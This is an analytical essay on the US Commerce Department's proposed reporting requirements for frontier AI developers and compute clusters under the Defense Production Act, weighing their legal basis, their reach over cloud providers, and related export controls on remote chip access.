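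Two groups concerned with AI safety asked for more reporting. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, worried that quarterly reports would miss sudden breakthroughs, and its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS also ask for reports between the quarterly dates. The Future of Life Institute, in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, welcomed the proposal as "a promising first step", but asked for broader quarterly reports and for companies to disclose unforeseen model behaviour within a week. The example of a run that begins soon after 15 April supports the case for faster reporting. A developer that found in May that its model could break into other computers might have had no duty to tell BIS until July or August. A one-week rule would have needed a careful definition of unforeseen behaviour, though,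 because models often surprise their developers in small ways.

IAPS also proposed a voluntary channel for employees and outside testers to report to BIS. An engineer could have used it to tell the government that a company's report left out a failed test. But the DPA's protection from liability covers people who disclose information because a DPA rule or order requires it, so a volunteer might not have qualified.

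Its last recommendation was that BIS share important safety information with other organisations, perhaps as a clearing house that sorted reports and passed them on. BIS deals with exports and industrial surveys, so a warning about biological weapons is of little use there unless it reaches people who work on biosecurity. BIS might have been able to share information within the government, but sharing it with outside groups would have conflicted with the confidentiality rule in section 705(d). Companies would probably also have answered less frankly if they expected their answers to be shared.

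### Which models of 2025 and 2026 would exceed 10^26 operations

In September 2024 BIS wrote that the model threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", relying on a count published that April, so the duty would mostly have applied to plans and clusters at that time. But Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, very probably exceeded the threshold. xAI trained it on a growing cluster in Memphis that had opened in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips. Each chip had a maximum speed close to 10^15 operations a second, which put the cluster almost exactly at the separate cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, about a month of training would have been enough to reach 10^26 operations.

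The leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to list reliably which later models passed the threshold. The size of their clusters allows a rough estimate. Running 100,000 such chips for ninety days at 40% utilisation comes to about 3 × 10^26 operations, and several American companies have since had clusters at least that large. Their biggest models of 2025 and 2026 have probably passed the threshold, but many of the smaller, cheaper models they sell probably have not.

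The threshold would also have missed some highly capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 matched leading American models on several tests of mathematics and programming. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, or piece of text, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek would not have had to report anyway, because it is a foreign company that trained the model abroad. But an American developer using similar methods could have trained an equally strong model without reporting it.

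Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models like R1 give better answers when they work on a problem for longer, so a company can improve the answers its customers get without more training. A threshold for training runs does not measure that improvement.

BIS expected to update the thresholds as the technology advanced, and noted that this might limit the number of additional companies that had to report. To have that effect, the updates would have had to raise the thresholds. Raising them would have kept the rule focused on a few rich companies but missed more of the efficient models, while lowering them would have covered those models and many more companies, including some whose models posed little risk. BIS never had to choose, although later state laws adopted the 10^26 figure.

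### The revocation and what became of the rule and the data

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that rescinded many of his predecessor's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies it as Executive Order 14148. The revocation ended the instruction to the Commerce Secretary to require reports from developers and cluster owners. BIS kept its power to conduct surveys, which comes from section 705 of the DPA and the 2012 delegation order, so it could still have sent AI developers another survey.

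The proposed rule never took effect. BIS had only 101 days between the end of the comment period and the order's revocation. It had not finished the rule by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The proposed section 702.7 does not appear in a 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Industrial Base Surveys—Data Collections*, which has only sections 702.1 to 702.6. It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule binds nobody, and no developer ever had to file one of the quarterly reports. To revive the plan, an administration would need another basis for the parts that relied on the revoked order and would probably have to ask for comments again.

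Section 705(d) still protects the survey answers that companies had already handed over, because that protection comes from the statute rather than Biden's order. BIS has not said publicly whether it kept the answers, gave them to other agencies or used them in a finished assessment. It told the Office of Management and Budget that it typically delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after the formal request for a study. Counted from January 2024, that would have been between January and July 2025, after the revocation. BIS may have completed a confidential report for officials or dropped the work, and its entry for the survey in the 2025 statement is consistent with either. The companies' training plans from early 2024 would be of little use to officials by now, but their descriptions of how they protect model weights could still help someone steal the weights.

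## Was the reporting requirement lawful?

No court ruled on whether the DPA allowed the government to demand reports from AI developers. President Biden's order cited the Act without naming a section, and BIS did not publish its reasoning until it proposed the rule of September 2024. From that notice and the wording of section 705, the government's case comes down to four premises:

1. Section 705 lets the President demand any information he needs to administer the Act or to study the industrial base.
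2. Frontier models and the clusters that train them belong to that base.
3. Recurring reports and test results measure what the industry can supply and how reliable it is.
4. No other rule of law forbids the demand.

The whole requirement was lawful only if all four are true, though a weakness in the third might have invalidated only some of the questions.

Republicans in Congress objected within weeks. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She complained that the President had used it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) reported that technology lobbyists and conservative activists had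 joined the opposition by late January, and that the administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the Act. *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, from the advocacy group National Taxpayers Union, called the AI requirement an overreach. The most detailed legal criticism was the Mercatus Center's *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), which argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history.

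The requirement had defenders too. The Institute for Law & AI called two of the public objections "legally dubious" in its July 2024 memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, though it found other features of the order unusual. Gerry Connolly, a Democratic congressman, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the President had an obligation to act on AI because Congress was doing nothing (The Washington Times, 2024). That argument would not have helped in court, because under the steel seizure ruling a President does not gain a power when Congress fails to legislate.

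### Information needed to administer the Act

Section 705 allows the President to demand what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. Mehra accepts that these words, taken alone, would give him wide discretion to make AI developers report. But she argues that he may use that discretion only to serve the Act's purposes, above all ensuring that the country has the goods and services its defense requires.

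Mehra relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court considered an order by President Clinton that barred the government from making large contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton based the order on similarly broad wording in a procurement statute. She reads the case as requiring a President to show a clear connection between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it, and a general claim that the order would do some good is not enough.

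*Reich* is weaker support for her position than it first appears. The judges struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labour law. In 1979 the same court had upheld an order that President Carter issued under the same procurement statute. Carter's order made contractors follow wage and price guidelines, and the court upheld it because lower prices could save the government money. Judges who accepted that connection would probably have accepted BIS's claim that it needed to know who was building powerful models before deciding whether to subsidise any of them.

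LawAI rejected two of the critics' objections. The first, that AI did not present a national emergency, is weak because section 705 does not require the President to declare one. The second was that the Act is about production and not restriction, but a duty to answer questions does not restrict what a company may build.

A statement by President George H. W. Bush supports the critics more strongly. In October 1992 he signed a bill that revived the DPA after a lapse of nearly eight months and required the government to build a database of industrial companies. Bush (1992), in *Statement Signing Defense Production Act Amendments*, wrote that using section 705 to fill the database "would intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of people in business. He told officials to ask companies to answer voluntarily, and not to use subpoenas, search warrants or other intrusive methods to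 fill the database without his approval.

LawAI treats the statement as evidence that Biden's peacetime use of section 705 was unusual. But Bush described the compulsory methods as legally permitted, so he was objecting to how far a government should go, not to its legal authority. He also limited his instruction to the database and left section 705 available for other programs. The first premise therefore holds if officials can name a decision under the Act that the information would help them make.

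### Commercial AI and the defense industrial base

AI developers sell mostly to consumers and ordinary businesses. Mehra argues that Presidents have used the DPA to deal with shortages and other tangible needs, whereas AI was not in short supply and earned more than $214 billion in the year after the order. She acknowledges that the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems, but she thinks the Act's structure and history limit even this term to supply problems.

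The government did not need to show a shortage to conduct a study, since one purpose of a study is to find out whether there is a shortage. The Act has also been used for purposes other than responding to shortages. Mehra's own history includes President Reagan's use of it for research on fibre optics and microelectronics for weapons. BIS had also surveyed makers of medicines and ordinary computer chips, most of whose customers are civilian, and LawAI found that BIS had assessed the AI sector itself as early as 1994.

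The Act's definitions help the government because the U.S. Congress defined "services" to include efforts needed to develop, produce or use an industrial resource or a "critical technology item". In the Federal Register, BIS also cited a congressional finding that the industrial base's ability to support national defense depends on its international competitiveness. The reporting requirement is even easier to justify for clusters than for models, because a data centre is a physical facility with a measurable output, much like the factories BIS usually asks about.

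Later events made the objection about commercial products harder to sustain. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its model on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Biden's order had made it harder for the company to argue that the DPA did not reach AI at all. He also noted the irony that Republicans had called Biden's much milder reporting requirement an overreach. Still, no court had approved the 2023 order, so a judge could treat it as evidence of how Presidents read the DPA but would not have to adopt that reading.

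The second premise is strong on supply, but a model's dangers are harder to fit into it. Congress defined homeland security, which is part of national defense, to include efforts "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorism". Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explains that emergency preparedness, also part of national defense, means preparing for hazards to the civilian population and limiting their effects, but it leaves open whether the AI disclosures qualified. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is certainly relevant to those subjects. But a company belongs to the industrial base because of what it can supply, and its product's dangers are relevant to an industrial study only if they affect what the defense industry can or must do.

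### A standing duty presented as a study

BIS had to justify asking the same companies for information every quarter, with no end date. LawAI called this unusual because earlier industrial base surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time. Section 705 mentions both reports and "industry studies", so each side can cite its wording.

BIS answered that AI changes too fast for a single survey, so it needed "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry". It could also have argued that Congress introduced industry studies with the word "includes", which usually precedes an example, not a complete list. The President may therefore be able to demand recurring reports to administer the Act even if they are not a study. BIS weakened this argument by placing the proposed rule among its regulations on industrial base surveys and by defending it as an assessment of industry.

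A standing reporting requirement under the DPA has a precedent. Since the 1990s the Commerce Department has required American arms exporters to report every year on offset agreements worth more than $5 million. In such an agreement the exporter partly compensates the foreign buyer, for example by making some of the weapon in the buyer's country. The government could cite these reports to argue that annual reporting is consistent with the Act. A critic could answer that Congress expressly told exporters to provide that information but gave AI developers no such instruction.

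The critic's answer is good but not decisive, because Congress sometimes expressly requires what an agency could already have demanded. BIS could also have repeated its January 2024 survey every year, which would have given it much of the same information. A court might have found it odd to allow four separate surveys but forbid one rule with four deadlines. But each survey would have needed its own defined purpose and its own check for existing data, and a standing rule could weaken those limits.

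### Safety tests and the charge of disguised regulation

Mehra argues that the reporting requirement looked more like preparation for future regulation than support for defense production. She quotes parts of Biden's order about ethical development, labels for AI-generated content, discrimination and lost jobs. Most of these passages come from the opening sections, which set out his general aims. The section that imposed the reporting requirement referred to national defense, and the four dangers it listed for testing did not include discrimination or job losses.

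The government had a better claim to some test results than to others. Tests of reliability and resistance to attack measure the quality of a possible defense product, such as a model that plans air force missions. A test of whether a model helps a novice grow a virus is a poor measure of that model's value to the military. BIS argued that such a result could show officials whether to invest in defenses against dangerous capabilities. The argument is plausible, but it takes more steps to link the result to defense, and with enough steps officials could link almost any product hazard to defense.

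The government could answer the charge of regulation by arguing that the order set no safety standard and did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A developer could report a terrible test result and legally release the model the next day, which makes the requirement substantially different from licensing. Companies might still have been more cautious because they knew officials would see the results, but most reporting duties have some effect of that kind.

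A company could also have challenged BIS's stated reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census. The law allowed the question, but the Court found that the department's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, was contrived. An AI developer could have argued that BIS was likewise using defense production as a cover for safety regulation, and cited the White House's January 2024 announcement, which singled out safety test results.

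The comparison with the census case is imperfect because BIS openly stated its interest in safety and explained how it related to defense. A judge might have found parts of the explanation weak, but giving a weak explanation is a different fault from giving a false reason. Mehra herself thinks a President could lawfully make companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries, or even make them train their models to counter cyberattacks. Such a training requirement would interfere with a developer's work far more than a questionnaire would. In her view, whether a demand is lawful depends heavily on how directly officials connect it to a defense need.

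### Major questions and the 2026 tariff ruling

Even if the wording of section 705 covered the reports, companies could have invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress when officials claim a power of great economic or political significance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to encourage a move from coal to renewable energy. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly granted such a power, as the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources v. Trump* recounts.

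Mehra thinks courts might have applied the doctrine to Biden's order. She had no figure for the order's cost but suggested that compliance work and delayed products could be expensive. She also noted that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and that 80 became law, which suggests the subject was politically important and that Congress had not yet dealt with it.

The likely costs were small by the standards of these cases. BIS estimated that the requirement would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, which would come to $1 million at a generous $200 an hour. The student-loan plan that the Court struck down in 2023 would have cost about $430 billion. Requiring AI companies to provide information is not necessarily an important political question, even though the state bills show that AI regulation is one. A challenge under the doctrine would have been stronger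 if BIS had tried to forbid training runs without its approval.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 changed parts of this debate. The Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on economic measures in national emergencies, did not authorise the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it. King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* that only three justices, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson agreed with the result but did not join that part of the opinion.

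Roberts rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergencies or foreign affairs, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). In recommending an order, Mehra had argued that a President could reduce the risk from the doctrine by aiming his demands at foreign threats, and she quoted an earlier opinion by Gorsuch in support. Gorsuch has now joined an opinion that makes that approach less safe. The Court remains divided, since Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, wrote in 2025 that the doctrine should not apply to national security or foreign policy.

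The reasoning that six justices shared is more helpful to the government. They found that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, because the Constitution gives taxation to Congress and the statute did not mention taxes. Section 705, by contrast, expressly gives the President power to obtain information and require reports, so BIS did not have to infer that power from a general word like "regulate".

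Roberts also pointed out that no President had imposed tariffs under IEEPA in about 50 years, as Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* notes. Critics of the AI rule could make a similar point about quarterly reports from companies that had received no DPA order. But BIS had used section 705 for compulsory surveys for decades, so only the schedule and the safety questions were new. On balance, the tariff ruling leaves the legal basis for a one-off survey as strong as before and gives companies a slightly stronger argument against a standing duty to report.

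### The end of judicial deference

When BIS sent its survey in January 2024, federal courts still followed a 1984 rule known as Chevron deference. If a statute was ambiguous, judges accepted the responsible agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether the Commerce Department could make fishing companies pay for the observers it required on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

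BIS proposed its AI rule ten weeks after the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, so it could not have asked a court to accept quarterly reports as an "industry study" merely because that reading of the statute was reasonable. NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, warned that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron had significant implications even for a wartime mobilisation under the DPA, and imagined large defence contractors suing to stop one.

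However, the Court also recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress may expressly give officials discretion, in which case judges decide how far it extends and whether officials used it reasonably. The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" closely fits that kind of grant. A judge would therefore have decided independently what counts as national defense or an industry study, but should have given the President some room to decide how much information he needed within those limits.

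The DPA leaves companies a way to bring such a challenge. Section 709 exempts regulations under the Act from the usual federal rulemaking procedures, though it requires at least 30 days for public comment, which BIS allowed. It does not exempt them from the separate provisions that let people challenge an agency's action in court.

### Searches, trade secrets and compelled speech

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies to demands for business records, but the government can easily meet the test. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers objected to reports that the Federal Trade Commission had ordered them to file. The Supreme Court held that such a demand is valid if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court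 upheld a rule that made banks report large cash transactions on an ongoing basis, so the Fourth Amendment does not forbid a reporting duty merely because it is continuing.

Questions about a cluster's location or a model's test results would probably have passed the test. BIS's plan to ask about further subjects would have been more vulnerable, because a demand may fail if it is too vague. A company must also be able to ask a neutral judge to review a demand before it is penalised for refusing, as the Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 case about hotel guest registers. BIS usually issues a subpoena and then goes to court, which gives the company that chance. An uninvited inspection of a data centre would normally need a warrant, even though section 705 mentions inspecting premises.

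The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that this property can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Court found that the agency could owe compensation for using or disclosing data submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality, but not for data submitted without one.

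Section 705(d) promises confidentiality, so a developer could reasonably expect officials not to publish its training methods. The exception for national defense would make a claim for compensation less certain, because a company would know about the exception when it answered. But an AI developer would have received nothing for its data, while Monsanto submitted its data in return for permission to sell pesticides. The remedy in *Monsanto* was money, not a right to withhold the data, so a company could not have used that case to avoid the survey if BIS kept the answers secret.

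The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the leading case on commercial disclosures, the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to include factual and uncontroversial information about their fees in advertisements. That case concerned statements to customers. Confidential answers to an agency might need less justification, since governments could hardly collect taxes or statistics if every form required a strong constitutional defence.

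A demand for opinions carries more legal risk than a demand for facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give those reports to the state on request. The court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, partly because it made companies give their views on what content was harmful. A developer that reports its number of training operations is stating a fact, but a demand from BIS to explain whether its model might influence political events would have been closer to the California requirement. BIS could have reduced the risk by asking for existing test records and having its own staff judge the danger.

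### Why the question never reached a judge

LawAI found that nobody had sued by July 2024. In January 2025, Mehra still described court review as a possibility, and there is no sign that anyone filed a challenge before President Trump revoked the order on January 20.

The companies best placed to sue had little reason to do so. Morrison Foerster noted that many leading developers had already promised voluntary disclosures on AI safety, and a public fight over a modest questionnaire might have harmed their relations with the government, a possible customer. Refusing to answer also risked prosecution. A cautious company would have had to ask a court for protection before the deadline, because winning after it had answered would not undo the disclosure. Companies that wanted to challenge the quarterly reporting duty would have had to wait for a final rule, which BIS never issued.

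### The firmer and weaker parts

A court could have upheld part of the requirement and struck down the rest, because some of the information BIS wanted was much more closely connected to defense production than other information.

| What companies had to provide | Legal footing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location and computing power of clusters | Firm | Measures productive capacity directly |
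| Current and planned training, in a single survey | Firm | Shows who could supply powerful models |
| Ownership and security of model weights | Fairly firm | A thief or saboteur could make a supplier unreliable |
| Existing tests of reliability and resistance to attack | Fairly firm | Measures quality for military use |
| Existing tests for help with biological weapons or self-replication | Uncertain | Concerns danger more than supply |
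| Quarterly reports with no end date | Uncertain | Congress authorised reports and studies but did not clearly authorise a standing regime |
| Answers on any further subject BIS chose | Weak | Officials must define an inquiry's scope first |

The January 2024 survey, if it kept to the subjects in the order, was therefore easier to defend than the rule that BIS proposed in September. The rule's weakest feature was also the easiest to correct, since BIS could have listed its questions and asked for comments before adding new ones. It could also have limited the quarterly duty to a fixed period, perhaps two years, and published a defense-related reason for each test it wanted to see. Even then, companies could have disputed the demand for tests of biological weapons risks. Congress could remove that doubt by amending section 705 to let officials ask about a technology's dangers as well as its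 supply.

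## How far the power reaches into data centres, cloud services and model tests

Section 705 covers information, reports, records and inspections. Its wording, which BIS quoted in its Federal Register notice of September 2024, suits facts that already exist. A company can look up how many chips it owns, but if it must report whether its model could help a novice make a nerve agent and has never checked, it has to hire specialists and run an experiment. The statute does not expressly distinguish between these two demands. No court has ruled on either for an AI company, so officials and developers can rely only on the wording and some rulings about other industries.

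### Companies that own machines but train nothing

The power would cover a property company that owned a cluster above the 2023 threshold of 10^20 operations a second and rented all of it to others. The relevant phrases are "any person" and "the capabilities of the United States industrial base". The owner is plainly a person, and a cluster is an industrial capability even when nobody is training a model on it, just as a shipyard is when idle. BIS read the power this way in 2024, when it claimed authority to question companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" a dual-use foundation model.

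The Act also supports asking companies where their AI computing hardware is. In the Act's statement of policy, the U.S. Congress said the government should encourage companies to spread industrial facilities around the country, so that an enemy could not cripple production by attacking a few areas. Officials cannot judge whether AI computing is too concentrated unless the owners tell them where it is.

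The owner in this example could answer all of these questions from its records. BIS's proposed rule would also have sent it questions about training, model weights and red-team results, which it could not usefully answer. Under the rule, the questions that followed any notification, even one about a cluster alone, "must address" those subjects. BIS explained elsewhere in the notice that only owners who also developed models would have to report on them. An owner that trained nothing could have said so, and section 705 would not have obliged it to find out more.

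The power is weaker over computers abroad. BIS meant to cover the foreign branches of American companies, but an industry study has to concern the American industrial base, and the DPA defines a domestic source largely by the work it does in the United States or Canada. An American company's cluster in Malaysia might still count because the company could use it remotely for defense work, but export control law is a safer basis for asking about it.

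### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

A cloud provider has records of who holds each account, how they pay, which chips they rent and for how long. These are "information" and "records" in the ordinary sense, so section 705 covers them. But the provider often does not know what its customers are running, because they may encrypt their data and their contracts may forbid the provider to look.

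Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 10^26 operations, enough for a reportable training run. The bill would be the same if the customer used the chips to answer its users' questions. If the customer trained one model on machines from two providers, neither provider could calculate the total.

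BIS could therefore ask for the rental records, and it could probably make the provider keep them for longer, because section 705 mentions "the keeping of such records". The text gives less support for a duty to monitor customers' programs or question customers about them. To "obtain" information from a person normally means to get what that person has. The better reading is that the DPA covers what the provider learns in running its business and does not require it to investigate its customers. BIS can send its own questions to the customer, who also counts as "any person".

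The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving records about a customer to the government, unless an exception applies. One exception lets an agency use an administrative subpoena authorised by statute to get a short list of facts, including the customer's name, address, method of payment, length of service and types of service used. Section 705 authorises subpoenas, so BIS could probably get those facts with one. A compulsory questionnaire might not be enough, and it is unclear whether "types of service" includes the number of chips.

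BIS could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for totals without names, such as how many customers rented more than 10,000 chips at once. If it needed detailed records of a named customer's use, it would probably have to get a court order or the customer's consent. The DPA's protection from liability might cover a provider that disclosed too much, but it would not clearly excuse officials from following the 1986 act. No court appears to have decided how the two statutes interact.

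### Foreign customers and the emergency powers law

The 2023 order's provisions on foreign customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute at issue in the 2026 tariff case. IEEPA lets the President require any person to keep records of the transactions it covers and to report on them before, during or after they take place. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the transaction must involve a foreign interest. In 2015, President Obama declared such an emergency over cyberattacks. In January 2021, President Trump relied on that emergency to order the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

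Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Providers would also have to stop foreign resellers from selling their services unless the resellers supplied the same reports. Section 4.2(d) required providers to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. Until the Secretary set other conditions, a model counted if its training passed the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster large enough to require reporting.

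The Commerce Department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and their owners, including names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses. A provider would have had to report a large foreign training run within 15 days of the transaction or of gaining "knowledge" of it. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A provider could not have ignored obvious signs, such as a customer asking for help connecting 30,000 chips for a single job, but would not have had to inspect every customer's work.

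The proposal would have required providers to create new records for the identity checks and to submit training reports based mostly on what they already knew. IEEPA is a better basis for both duties than section 705, because it expressly covers records and reports of transactions and does not require a link to the industrial base. A wilful violation of IEEPA can also bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, far more than under the DPA. The tariff ruling does not undermine this use of IEEPA, since the Court objected to a power that Congress had not mentioned. Providers could still have objected under the Stored Communications Act, which also protects foreign customers.

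The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the department had issued no final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect training reports but left in place Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks. No final rule on identity checks appears to have followed either. Even a final rule would not have covered an American developer renting from an American provider, which is the usual arrangement for frontier models.

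### What export controls reveal about chips

A company that wants to send advanced chips abroad often needs a licence from BIS, and must state in its application who will receive them and where. BIS can also make exporters keep records and hand them over. These powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, so a lapse of the DPA would not affect them. But a sale between two American companies inside the country is not normally an export, so BIS learns little under this law about chips that stay in the United States.

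For years the export controls covered hardware but mostly not its remote use. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

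BIS looked for other ways to learn about these customers. In October 2024 it offered approved foreign data centres quicker access to chips, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers to win approval. In May 2025 BIS told suppliers to treat training models for Chinese-headquartered companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The guidance gave suppliers a reason to ask questions but did not require regular reports.

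BIS published a much broader rule on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies owned from those countries. The rule also applies if a data centre later changes how it uses its chips, even if their current holder took no part in the original sale (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

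The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Together, these chips would have less than 1% of the speed of the smallest cluster covered by the 2023 order, and at 40% utilisation they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS set the figure to limit Chinese access to computing, so the rule covers many customers who are far from training a frontier model.

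Much of the information goes to the supplier first. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers, and a supplier that cannot get enough information must resolve the doubt before it ships anything. The data centre may have to investigate its customers to satisfy the supplier. BIS can get even foreign companies to do this because they want the chips, though it could hardly send them a DPA survey.

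Two parts of the rule send reports directly to BIS. A data centre can serve a Chinese company without the licence if it provides computing only for a commercial recommender system, the software that ranks products or videos for users, but someone has to file the arrangement with BIS. To make that claim honestly, the data centre must know what its customer is running. The other report concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Suppliers can ship to American-headquartered companies there without the country licence if they report every month on:

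- the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its classification and its computing power;
- the quantity and the date.

An American developer's new cluster in Malaysia would show up in these reports. Officials could estimate its maximum speed from the number and type of chips, but they would not know whether the developer was training anything on it.

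WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it express power over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. A company could argue that BIS would not have asked for a power it already had. BIS can reply that export law has long treated a change in an item's end use as a kind of transfer, and that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have. No court has decided whether the rule is valid, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. BIS probably has authority to restrict the chips and demand records of how a data centre uses them, but its authority to require a licence for the sale of computing time as such is more doubtful.

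Two bills in Congress may soon settle some of this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a revised AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify where advanced chips are, and would make manufacturers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

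The bill does not say how to verify a chip's location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Each check gives new evidence of the chip's location with little burden on the owner, but does not show what the chip is calculating.

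The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained both measures. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed on 3 December to include them in the final text. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Nvidia had meanwhile announced that it would make some overseas cloud providers verify the location of its chips, so some checks may begin without a law.

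### Red-team results the company already has

A developer that has tested whether its model can help with biological weapons usually has a report, transcripts of the model's answers and notes on what the testers tried. All of these are "records, and other writings". BIS can demand them if it can show that it needs them for a purpose under the Act. For tests of danger, showing that need is harder than showing that the documents are covered. The statement of policy helps somewhat, because it says officials should use the Act's powers to make the country less vulnerable to terrorist attacks.

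BIS could also ask the outside firm that ran the test for information. "Any person" includes testers as well as developers, and BIS's rules do not let a firm refuse because it signed a non-disclosure agreement. Officials could then compare the developer's summary with the tester's report. A company could probably withhold some documents that its lawyers had commissioned for legal advice, because section 705 does not expressly remove the ordinary legal privileges.

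Even when the facts exist, a developer may have to search thousands of transcripts, count how often the model refused and write a summary to answer some questions. This is still reporting, because companies do the same kind of work when they break down sales by factory for an ordinary BIS survey.

A power limited to existing results could lead a nervous company to test less, because careful testing would give it more to disclose. BIS could discourage this by asking which tests a company had considered but not run, and why. Officials could then compare its answer with what other developers had done.

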